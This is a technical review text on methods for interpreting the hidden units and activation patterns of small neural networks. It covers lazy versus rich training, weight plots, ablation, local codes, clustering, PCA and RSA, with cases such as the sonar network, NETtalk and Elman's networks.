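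There is also evidence that nonlinear networks can learn much as linear ones do. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) proved in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases learn exactly as linear networks do if the data meet certain symmetry conditions. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because they also proved that the only odd functions (functions whose output changes sign when the input does) these networks can express are linear. Ordinary networks do have biases, so a more helpful result is the finding in *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* that adding biases brought the learning of ReLU networks closer to that of linear ones in experiments. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) notes that nonlinear networks also behave almost linearly when weight decay is so strong that they can barely learn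 anything.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, found a case where the choice of activation function matters a great deal. Each input has a shape (square or circle) and a colour (red or blue). They asked whether the hidden-layer direction from circles to squares is the same for red items as for blue ones. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. If they are parallel, a probe trained to recognize shape on red items should also work on blue ones.

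When the targets are shape and colour, a linear network reaches a similarity of 1 whatever the inputs. Very wide networks with an S-shaped activation function come close to 1. In very wide ReLU networks, the similarity depends on how strongly the inputs vary with the exclusive-or of shape and colour, which separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. If this variation is no stronger than the variation with shape, the similarity still reaches 1. If it is four times as strong, the formula gives about −0.08, so the network has no common direction for shape even though the targets are still shape and colour.

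Several theories now address nonlinear networks directly. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain stage-like learning in a broad class of networks, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) treats two-layer networks, including some that learn modular addition. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field but concede that no unified framework for nonlinear learning exists. They also expect the eventual theory to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted" cases, and the family-tree network fits that description well. For small networks, the linear theory is most useful for predicting the order in which they learn distinctions that appear as correlations between inputs and outputs.

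### Rich and lazy training

All of this assumes small starting weights. A network with one hidden unit, no activation function and an input of 1 shows what changes when the weights start large. Its output is vw, where w is the incoming weight and v is the outgoing weight. The target is 1.

Suppose both weights start at 0.1. Training raises both to 1, so the hidden unit's activation grows tenfold. Now suppose w starts at 10 and v at 0. Training raises v to about 0.1 and moves w only from 10 to 10.0005. Both networks reach the target, but in the second one the hidden unit hardly changes, and the output unit learns to use its existing activation.

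Researchers call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a condition that guarantees lazy training when the error is the squared difference:

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ × ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖² ≪ 1

The first factor is the distance between the starting outputs, f₀, and the targets, y. Df₀ is the rate at which the outputs change as the weights change, and D²f₀ measures how quickly that rate changes. If κ is small, the outputs can reach the targets before the weights have moved far enough to change the hidden layer much. In the example, κ is 49.5 for the small starting weights and 0.01 for the large ones.

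Large starting weights make κ small as long as the starting outputs are similar in size to the targets. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant has the same effect, as does making the hidden layer very wide if the output is divided by the square root of the number of hidden units. Dividing by the number of hidden units instead keeps training rich.

Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training a "student" network with 20 hidden ReLU units to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three. The student's hidden units turned towards the teacher's three directions when its starting weights were small, but barely moved when the starting weights were large. Training error was close to zero in both cases, even though only the first student had learned the teacher's features. In a larger version with 100 inputs, the error on new data rose with the size of the starting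 weights. Simon and colleagues reproduced the contrast with 200 hidden units by changing only the constant that multiplies the output, from 0.1 for rich training to 30 for lazy.

Chizat and colleagues also trained a much larger network, VGG-11, to sort small photographs into ten categories. It classified 89.7% of the test images correctly after normal training but only 61.7% after lazy training. The gap probably exaggerates the value of learned features, because it was partly due to poor training. The lazy network classified only 61.0% of its *training* images correctly. Another group's lazy network, designed to avoid this difficulty, scored 77.4%, and a method that used fixed random features scored 84.2%. Learned features gave the best result, but a score in the eighties would not be enough to prove that a network had learned features.

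### The first training step

Simon and colleagues note that definitions of feature learning vary, but all require at least that the hidden activations change from their starting values. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how much one step of gradient descent changes the network. They studied very wide linear networks, scaled so that training is rich, and measured the similarity between the activation patterns of every pair of inputs.

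The hidden layers begin to reflect the task after one training step. They represent two inputs more similarly if both resemble examples with positive targets, or if both resemble examples with negative ones. This change is five times as large in the second hidden layer as in the first, and 14 times as large in the third.

A hidden layer can move towards the task during training without its features becoming more useful. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations before and after one training step, with a penalty on large weights. The new predictions were the old ones multiplied by a constant of at least 1, so if the sign of the output decided between two categories, the answers would stay the same. For numerical targets, the larger predictions can reduce the error, but only when the inputs vary strongly along a direction related to the target. When the inputs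 vary equally in all directions, the best predictions from the new features are no better than the best from the untrained network. This result covers only one step in a linear network, and longer training can do much more.

### Why the untrained network is the baseline

To show that a network has learned a feature, researchers need to compare it with the same network before training. Otherwise they may credit training with a feature that the random weights already provided, such as the easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' study. The comparison also reveals networks that stay near their starting point for other reasons, such as cybertronai's sigmoid version of the family-tree network.

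In the network with the canary and the salmon, a linear probe separates animals from plants perfectly both before and after training, so its score doesn't show what the network learned. Before training, the 16 hidden units give the four items four random activation patterns, and a linear probe can split four such patterns into any two groups. It does equally well on a meaningless grouping, such as the canary and the oak against the salmon and the rose.

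Before training, the distances between the patterns differ only by chance. After training from small weights, the canary's pattern is 1.41 units from the salmon's and 1.65 from the oak's, because the canary and the oak also differ along the animal–plant direction. But a difference of this size, about 17%, could arise by chance among 16 random units, so a single untrained network is a weak baseline. The comparison should include several untrained networks, each with a different random seed.

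## Reading one hidden unit at a time

Comparing a trained network with untrained ones shows whether training changed a hidden layer, but not what any particular unit responds to. In a small network, researchers can examine a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, the inputs that activate it, its response to small changes, and the errors that appear when they remove it. These methods can lead to quite different descriptions of the same unit.

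### Incoming weights

A unit in the first hidden layer has one weight per input, so researchers can draw its weights in the same arrangement as the inputs. They draw each weight as a square whose size shows the weight's magnitude and whose colour shows its sign.

Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, drew such plots for a network that classified artificial sound patterns. The network had 54 inputs, 24 hidden units and two output units. The inputs gave the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments. Each pattern contained one track, which either stayed at the same frequency or rose through two bands at the start, and the network had to distinguish the two types. The track's frequency and starting time varied, and random noise often hid the rise.

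Plaut and Hinton first trained the network on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. It learned to use accidental patterns in the noise and did poorly on new examples, so they switched to generating a fresh example every time. After 250,000 of these, the network was right 97.8% of the time. They think this is close to the best possible score, because the noise can make a rising track look exactly like a level one.

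In the plots, the units with positive weights to the "rising" output had most of their weight on the part of the input where the two kinds of track differ. The rising track had 20 versions (four frequencies and five starting times). Each unit covered several versions, and several units covered each version, so a plot of one unit shows only part of the solution. Plaut and Hinton point out that the best weights for one unit depend on the weights of all the others.

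These plots are readable partly because the inputs have a natural layout, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Weight decay also made them easier to read, as it did in the family-tree network.

Even a clear plot can mislead if the inputs are correlated. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and a unit has a weight of +3 from one and −2 from the other. Whenever the second input rises by 1, so does the first, and the unit's weighted sum rises by 1, even though the second input seems from the plot to turn the unit down. Weights of +1 and 0 would have the same effect on these data.

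The scale of the inputs matters too. A weight of 10 on an input that varies between 0 and 0.1 can change the sum by at most 1, while a weight of 2 on an input that varies between 0 and 1 can change it by up to 2. In a second hidden layer, the incoming weights apply to the outputs of other hidden units, so a plot of them means little until someone has interpreted those units.

### The sonar network

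One of the best-known early attempts to interpret hidden units is Gorman and Sejnowski's *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988). Their network had to tell a metal cylinder from a roughly cylindrical rock by sonar echo. Scott Fahlman maintains the data set, and its documentation, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, describes the set-up.

The 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from the rock, were recorded from many angles. The sonar pulse was a chirp, a sound that rises in frequency. The network received each echo as 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band over a certain period. People had designed the processing that produced these numbers, so the network did not have to learn from the raw sound that frequency bands were a useful way to describe an echo.

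This processing also limits what a weight plot can show. The chirp rises in frequency, so the higher bands are measured later. A hidden unit with large weights from the last few inputs could be responding to high frequencies or to the late part of the echo, because the inputs don't separate frequency from time.

Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks with 0 to 24 hidden units and two output units, one for each object. In one set of experiments they divided the echoes at random, training on 192 and testing on the other 16, and repeated this until every echo had been in a test set. The scores varied a lot from one division to another, presumably because some training sets had too few echoes from certain angles. They then grouped similar echoes and divided every group between a training set and a test set, which had 104 echoes each. The table gives average percentages of correct answers.

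| Hidden units | Training, balanced split | Test, balanced split | Test, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 73.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 96.2 | 85.7 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 98.1 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 90.4 | 84.7 |
| 24 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 84.5 |

On the balanced split, most of the improvement came with the first two hidden units. The number of weights can't explain this, because if every unit has a bias, the network without hidden units has 122 weights and biases and the one with two hidden units has 128. The results for 12 and 24 hidden units differ by only about one test echo, which is too little to mean much.

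A nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar known echo, scored 82.7%. The larger networks scored higher on the balanced split, so they probably did more than compare new echoes with stored ones.

Wisniewski, DeLong and colleagues (2013) report in *Exploring the capacity of neural networks to recognize objects from dolphin echoes* that Gorman and Sejnowski's networks learned features similar to those that human listeners said they used. This secondary account does not name the features. The three trained listeners in the original study each classified 100 of the echoes and got between 88% and 97% right, although they may have used information in the sound that the 60 numbers left out.

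A hidden unit's agreement with listeners' descriptions is only moderate evidence of what it encodes. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that people may rely on cues they find hard to put into words, and that researchers have to analyse the echoes to confirm the cues people do report.

In their own experiment, they applied weight analysis to a similar task. Twenty networks, each with 40 inputs, 30 hidden units and three output units, learned to identify wood, copper and ceramic objects from series of 18 echoes. The inputs were the loudness and main frequency of each echo, plus the average and spread of both over the series. After training on echoes from the front of the objects, the networks identified all three objects more accurately than chance from four new angles.

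To see which inputs mattered, the researchers averaged the absolute values of the weights from each input to the hidden units. The hidden units depended on a combination of frequency and loudness, and on how they changed over the series. Neither input had larger weights throughout. In an earlier study, most human listeners had mentioned frequency and timbre, but only some had mentioned loudness.

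An average like this shows how strongly an input affects the hidden layer, but not which object it counts towards. The researchers therefore also looked at the hidden units in one representative network that had the strongest positive and negative weights to each output.

### Preferred inputs

Another way to interpret a unit is to look for the input patterns that activate it most. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the weights directly determine these patterns. If every input can vary between 0 and 1, the unit's activation is highest when all inputs with positive weights are 1 and all inputs with negative weights are 0.

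The input that most activates a hidden unit may never occur in the task. In Plaut and Hinton's network, each unit responded to several kinds of rising track, so its ideal input would probably contain parts of several tracks at once, while every real example contained just one. For units in later layers, researchers can start from some input and repeatedly adjust it to raise the unit's activation, but the result can be just as unnatural.

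Alternatively, researchers can search real examples for the ones that excite the unit most. This avoids unnatural inputs, but the result depends on which examples they try. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) give the example of a neuron in a human patient that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The patient saw only about 100 images, and by a later estimate, another 50 to 150 images would also have excited the neuron. With a small network, researchers can often test every input the network is supposed to handle.

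A list of the inputs that activate a unit most strongly also leaves out how the unit responds to other inputs. The generation unit in Hinton's family-tree network had three levels of activation. Its strongest inputs would all be people from one generation, so the list would not show that the unit also separated the other two generations.

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) trained a network to classify handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units, and 10 output units. For each hidden unit, they averaged all the training images that turned it on and all those that left it off. Subtracting one average from the other gives a map of the image regions associated with the unit being on.

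This works well for a unit that responds to ink in a particular place, but it can fail for a unit that responds to a combination of pixels. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes the exclusive-or of two pixels, and all four combinations of their values are equally common. Neither pixel is then correlated with the unit's activity, so the map is blank at both, even though they alone determine whether the unit is on.

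The averages also treat an image that barely turns a unit on the same as one that excites it strongly.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a unit's activation changes when something in the input changes. For a sigmoid unit in the first hidden layer with activation h, the sensitivity to a small change in input i is

∂h/∂xᵢ = h(1 − h) × wᵢ

The slope of the sigmoid, h(1 − h), is the same for all inputs to the unit, so the sensitivities have the same pattern as the weights and differ only in overall size. For these units, testing small input changes shows nothing that a weight plot does not. The method is more useful in deeper layers, because it combines the weights of all the layers between the input and the unit.

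To measure a unit's sensitivity to an input, researchers have to choose how large a change to make and which inputs to start from. For example, a sigmoid unit might have an activation of 0.99 and a weight of 4 from an input that is currently 1. The sigmoid's slope at that point is 0.0099, so lowering the input by 0.01 lowers the activation by only about 0.0004, and the input seems to have almost no effect. But changing the input from 1 to 0 lowers the weighted sum from about 4.6 to 0.6 and the activation from 0.99 to 0.64. A ReLU unit whose weighted sum is well below zero has a sensitivity of exactly 0 to small changes, even if a larger change would turn it on.

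Changing a meaningful property of the input can also be more informative than changing a single number. Dean Pomerleau built a network that steered a vehicle along roads. For a network like that, a researcher could move the edge of the road sideways in the image and record how each hidden unit responds. If a unit's activation changes smoothly with the position of the edge, that is better evidence that the unit encodes that position than a list of sensitive pixels. The researcher still has to guess which property to vary. *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993) is about this kind of analysis.

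### Outgoing weights

Everything so far concerns what drives a unit. Its effect on the answer depends on its outgoing weights. In the digit network, Yerrapati and colleagues describe the strongest weights from the second hidden layer to five of the ten digits. Sorting them by unit gives this table:

| Hidden unit | Positive weights to | Negative weights to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 6 | 9 |
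| 3 | 3, 6 | 9 |
| 4 | – | 0, 6 |
| 5 | – | 0, 1, 6 |
| 6 | 0, 1 | – |
| 7 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |

The table does not fit very well with the idea that the hidden units of a digit classifier detect strokes and loops, which the output layer then combines into digits. Unit 6 counts towards both 0 and 1, although a 0 is a loop and a 1 is usually a single line. Unit 5 counts against 0, 1 and 6. The researchers describe each unit by the digits it counts towards or against, not by parts of digits, and conclude that the network does not rely on any single unit. Their weights come from one trained network, so units in other networks may have different roles.

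The highest output determines the answer, so a unit's effect depends on the differences between its outgoing weights, not on their signs. If a unit has a weight of 2 to the digit 3 and a weight of 3 to every other digit, all its weights are positive, but it makes the answer "3" less likely whenever it is on. Adding the same amount to all ten of a unit's outgoing weights could make every negative weight in a table like this one positive without changing any answer.

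The size of a unit's outgoing weight can also mislead, because the unit's contribution to an output is that weight times its activation. A ReLU unit with a large outgoing weight may be off, and so contribute nothing, for nearly all inputs.

*Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) is the clearest case for examining both a unit's inputs and its outputs. Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to recover the curvature of a surface from the shading in an image. Hidden units helped recover curvature, but judged by the inputs that excited them, they looked like edge or bar detectors. Neuroscientists commonly describe cells in the visual cortex with similar preferences that way.

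Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. Under slanting light, the brightness of a gently sloping matte surface depends roughly on its slope. Say that the brightness is 0.5 + 0.3 × slope, and that a hidden unit subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right:

| Image | Brightness on the left | Brightness on the right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat surface, slope 0.2 throughout | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
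| Curved surface, slope from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| More curved surface, slope from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Sharp edge from black to white | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A sharp edge excites the unit far more than any of the surfaces, so a search for its preferred input would find an edge. But on smooth surfaces the difference is proportional to the curvature, which the next layer needs.

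Lehky and Sejnowski distinguish a unit's receptive field, the pattern of inputs that excite or inhibit it, from its projective field, the pattern of its outgoing connections. They argue that a unit's function arises from both. They could easily see that "edge detector" was the wrong description in their network because they had chosen the task. Someone who recorded the same responses in a brain would not have had that advantage.

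### Ablation

In ablation, researchers remove or silence a unit and record what the network then gets wrong. Unlike the other methods, ablation directly tests whether the network's answers depend on the unit.

Rumelhart and colleagues, for example, trained a network with two hidden units to recognize symmetrical rows. Of the 64 possible rows, 56 are asymmetrical. Each of these turns on one hidden unit, and its reversed version turns on the other, so each unit responds to 28. If one unit is stuck at 0, the network will wrongly call its 28 rows symmetrical and still get the other 36 right, which matches what the weights suggest.

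The effect of replacing a hidden unit's activation depends on the replacement value. In the exclusive-or network that the same researchers trained, the hidden unit switches the output off when neither input is on. If the unit is fixed at 0, the network fails only on 00. If it is fixed at 1, the output is always off, so the network fails on 01 and 10 instead.

Ablating one unit at a time also misses features that several units share. Weight decay can split a feature between two units with similar weights, and if either is enough to produce the right answer, removing one causes no errors. A researcher might then conclude that neither unit matters. Removing units in groups avoids this mistake but takes more work. A layer of 12 units has 66 pairs and 4,095 groups of any size. Testing them all is manageable in a network as small as the sonar one but not in a much larger one.

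The errors also don't identify what the unit responds to. If the sonar network began to misclassify some rocks as cylinders, a researcher would still need to work out what the echoes from those rocks had in common.

### When single units stand for categories

All these methods would be easier to apply if each category had its own hidden unit. Gale and colleagues trained networks on artificial data to test when this happens.

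The data set had 500 examples, 50 for each of ten categories. Each input was a string of 500 bits, divided into ten blocks of 50, one block per category. In an example of a given category, every bit in that category's block was 1 and the other bits were random. In the standard data, about a third of the random bits were 1. A hidden unit that added up one block would therefore get 50 for examples of that block's category and about 17 for the others, which made a local code easy to learn.

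Most of the networks had 50 output units. The target for each category was a pattern with 25 of them on, so that the outputs did not provide a local code. The networks learned to classify every example correctly.

A unit counted as a local code if a gap of more than 0.05 separated its activations for one category from its activations for all others. Some of these units switched on for their category, and others switched off for it. If activations were assigned to examples at random, the chance of such a separation for a given category would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁹, so these units did not pass by luck.

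Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were local codes. The number of local codes peaked in networks with 1,000 hidden units, while their share of the hidden units peaked in networks with 500. Gale and colleagues suggest that a very large layer has so much spare capacity that local codes are no longer needed.

They also varied dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the hidden units at each step:

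| Dropout | Networks trained | Average number of local codes | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 0–125 |

Heavy dropout clearly increases the average number of local codes, but the usual amounts, 20 to 50%, make little difference. At 90%, the number also varied widely between networks, from none to over 100.

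The researchers propose that local codes protect against noise. With 20% dropout, a feature spread over the whole layer loses some of its units at every step. A feature encoded by a single unit is untouched 80% of the time and lost completely the other 20%, unless other units duplicate it. There were ten categories and an average of 74 local codes, so many of the codes must have been duplicates. This fits the explanation, though the experiment does not test it directly. Duplicates would also make these units look unimportant under ablation, if removing one leaves several others that do the same job.

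Local codes depended strongly on the shared block. When Gale and colleagues switched a random fraction P of its bits to 0 in each example, networks with 500 hidden units had roughly 20.6 − 30.7√P local codes. Switching off a tenth of the block cut the number from about 21 to 11. At around 40%, almost none were left, even though the block still had nearly twice as many 1s as the random blocks. Fewer examples per category and sparser random bits both produced more local codes, perhaps because they made the shared block a more useful shortcut.

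Surprisingly, very few hidden units became local codes when the network had ten output units, one per category. Gale and colleagues suspect that a network benefits from some local codes and develops them in the hidden layer only if the output layer does not already supply them. Another possible reason is that with the 50-unit targets, each output unit must pick out its own group of categories, and a local code makes any grouping easy, as it did for the red and blue shapes.

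Most classifiers, including the sonar and digit networks, have one output unit per category. Gale and colleagues therefore expect local codes to be very rare in the last hidden layer of such networks, and more likely in the middle layers of deep networks.

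## Reading the activation pattern of the whole layer

Few hidden units in a typical classifier stand for a single category, so researchers also study the activation pattern of the whole layer to find out which inputs the network represents similarly.

Take an invented network that learns where a household keeps things. Its output categories are "indoors" and "outdoors", and its three hidden ReLU units have these activations:

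| Input | Kept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | indoors | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| Dog | outdoors | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Fork | indoors | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Spoon | indoors | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Hammer | outdoors | 0 | 0 | 10 |

### Cluster trees

The usual measure of the difference between two patterns is their Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The patterns for fork and spoon differ by 2, 1 and −2, so their distance is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The ten pairs have these distances:

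| | Dog | Fork | Spoon | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 15.3 | 15 | 19.2 |
| Dog | | 17.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Fork | | | 3 | 15 |
| Spoon | | | | 12 |

Hierarchical clustering turns such a table into a tree. Each pattern starts as its own group, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. Under complete linkage, one common rule, the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. The fork and spoon merge first, at a distance of 3, and then the cat and dog, at 6. The hammer joins the fork and spoon at 15, its distance from the fork. The last merge, at 19.2, joins the animals to the tools. The two main branches of the tree are therefore animals and tools, although neither is an output category.

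Another rule, single linkage, uses the two nearest members instead. Here it gives the same tree, with the last two merges at 12 and 15. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) applies the same idea to much larger classifiers. It raises a distance threshold step by step and tracks which activation patterns become connected, which shows when examples of different categories merge. Repeating this for several layers shows at what depth the categories separate. The paper also tests whether the separation survives noise in the inputs or compression of the network.

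Clustering produces a tree from any set of patterns, whether or not they form a hierarchy. McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe warn that a convincing tree can come from properties that cut across each other. In the household network, for example, the inputs differ both in kind and in where people keep them, but the tree shows only the difference in kind.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which the patterns vary most. The first component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier components.

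In the household network, the average pattern is (8, 7, 8), and the first component has the weights ⅓, ⅔ and ⅔. Subtracting the average from the cat's pattern leaves (5, 7, 4). Multiplying these numbers by the weights and adding the results gives the cat's score on the first component, 5 × ⅓ + 7 × ⅔ + 4 × ⅔ = 9. The second component has the weights ⅔, ⅓ and −⅔.

| Input | First component | Second component |
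|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 3 |
| Dog | 9 | −3 |
| Fork | −6 | 6 |
| Spoon | −6 | 3 |
| Hammer | −6 | −9 |

The first component, which explains 65% of the variance, separates animals from tools. The second, which explains the other 35%, is positive for everything kept indoors and negative for everything kept outdoors. No single unit separates indoor from outdoor items.

This example was built so that two components are enough, but real layers usually need more. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* describes a network with 300 hidden units that learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words. Its first three components accounted for only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance.

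One can check a two-dimensional plot by comparing the distances in it with the distances between the original patterns. When Bullinaria plotted the average patterns for 65 letter-sound pairs on the first two components, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was only 0.56, where 1 would mean that both sets had the same order. Multidimensional scaling, which moves the points to match the original order of distances as closely as possible, raised the correlation to 0.82.

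### Comparing two networks by their distances

Suppose a second network learns the household task with only two hidden units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 15 | 12 |
| Dog | 15 | 6 |
| Fork | 0 | 15 |
| Spoon | 0 | 12 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 |

The second network's first unit is a pure animal detector, and no unit in the first network behaves the same way. The networks also have different numbers of units, so their patterns can't be compared number by number. But the distance between the patterns for cat and dog is 6 in both networks, and the other nine distances match too.

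Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, makes this comparison. It measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. The correlation here is 1, the highest possible value. (Other ways to compare networks differ in what they count as the same representation.)

RSA can also compare a hidden layer with a set of categories. In a table for the household network's targets, the distance is 0 for two things kept in the same place and 1 for two things kept in different places. This table correlates at only about 0.2 with the hidden layer's distances. A similar table for animals and tools reaches 0.76, because the difference between animals and tools accounts for more of the variance.

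### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) is the best-known early study of whole activation patterns. Its network, NETtalk, learned to read English aloud by turning letters into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech. English spelling makes this difficult. The letter "a", for example, sounds different in "gave" and "have".

NETtalk received seven letters at a time and had to give the phoneme for the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed into 80 hidden units, which fed into 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stood for features of pronunciation, such as the position of the tongue, and the other five marked stress and syllable boundaries. The network's answer was the phoneme whose code was closest to the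 outputs.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network on 1,024 words of a child's transcribed speech. After 50 passes through these words, it got 95% of the phonemes right. It scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child without further training, so it had learned regularities that applied to new text. Early in training, it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. This fits the theory that networks tend to learn broad distinctions first.

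The hidden-layer study used a network that had learned 1,000 common dictionary words, also to 95%. Each input strongly activated about 20% of the network's hidden units. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activation patterns for each of 79 combinations of a letter and a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", and built a cluster tree from the averages by complete linkage. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. The next most important distinction among the vowels was the letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

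They repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units in different networks that had the same function. Yet the three trees had the same main branches and differed only in details. Comparing single units would not have revealed this agreement, which RSA would have quantified.

The agreement is less surprising given that all the networks learned from the same inputs and targets, and the targets already distinguished vowels from consonants. Three output units encoded tongue height in vowels, and hardly any consonants used them. A network that reproduces this code must separate vowels from consonants somewhere, so the main split in the tree may reflect the researchers' choice of output code.

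### Vowels and English spelling

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, ruled out that explanation by giving the network a one-hot output code, which made the targets for every pair of phonemes equally different. After training on 16,000 dictionary words, this version got 90% of the phonemes right in 1,000 words it had not seen.

Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes and clustered the averages. Vowels and consonants again formed separate branches, with two exceptions, but this time the consonants grouped mostly by letter. For instance, the first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test" formed one group because the letter "t" can stand for all of them, as it does for the "sh" sound in "nation". The original network had probably grouped consonants by sound because its output code gave similar sounds similar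 targets.

The vowels appeared to group by how people pronounce them. Vowels made at the front of the mouth, such as those in "Pete" and "bit", separated from those made at the back, as in "lute" and "book". Each group then divided by tongue height. The new output code included neither property.

Rosenberg measured the match with factor analysis, which here meant PCA followed by a rotation that makes the components easier to interpret. Three factors described the hidden patterns of ten simple vowels. Weighted sums of these factors predicted the textbook values for place of articulation (front or back) and for height, each with a correlation of 0.96. Three random numbers per vowel would typically give a correlation of around 0.6, because three predictors can partly fit ten values by chance.

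The network seemed to have discovered something about the human mouth from text alone. Rosenberg then looked for the same structure in the dictionary, by counting how often each letter spells each vowel. These are the percentages for five of the ten:

| Vowel in | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete | 0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |
| bit | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
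| bat | 99.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lute | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0 |
| book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The high front vowels in "Pete" and "bit" share the letters "e", "i" and "y", and the two high back vowels, in "lute" and "book", share "o" and "u". Factor analysis of the spelling percentages predicted place of articulation with a correlation of 0.95, almost as well as the hidden layer did. For height the correlation was 0.79, which is not clearly better than chance, since the analysis used four factors and four random numbers would typically give around 0.7.

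So the hidden layer did encode place of articulation, but training may not have created that structure. English spells similar vowels in similar ways, so the similarity could have come from the network's inputs. The result for height is more interesting because predicting height may require several letters, as Rosenberg suggests. If so, the hidden layer would have had to combine them.

Researchers who find any structure in a hidden layer should repeat the analysis on the inputs and on the targets as a control. They must average the inputs in the same way as the activation patterns. In NETtalk, for example, the input codes for the letters "e" and "i" are no more alike than those for "e" and "o". The similarity between the vowels in "Pete" and "bit" appears only in the average of all the inputs for each sound.

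### Elman's word-prediction networks

The targets can also contain more structure than their codes show. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained a network to read a stream of words and predict the next one. The network was recurrent, meaning its hidden layer received its own previous activation pattern along with the current word. It stored this pattern in 150 context units, one for each hidden unit.

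A computer program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from 29 words, using templates such as "human, eating verb, food". The words had one-hot codes, so neither the input nor the output marked any word as a noun or a verb. The network could not predict the next word with certainty, but it could learn how likely each word was. After six passes through the sentences, its outputs were close to the true probabilities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.916.

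Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree had two main branches, nouns and verbs. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals, with large and small animals in separate groups. Foods and breakable things also formed groups. The verbs divided by whether they needed an object, could take one or never took one.

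Part of this tree could be an artefact of the averaging, as Elman acknowledges in a footnote crediting Tony Plate. Hidden activations in a recurrent network depend on the preceding words, and words of the same kind tend to follow the same words, so their average activations could be similar even without learning. To check, Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,500 individual patterns. None landed in the branch of a different word, so the averages were not hiding a mixture of different words' patterns. But an untrained network might pass the same test, because each word's own input unit pushes all of that word's patterns in the same direction.

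In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the trained network without further learning. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had never learned anything about "zog", so the words before it must have determined its position.

The natural control is an untrained recurrent network. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* reports that even randomly generated networks show a surprising amount of clustering.

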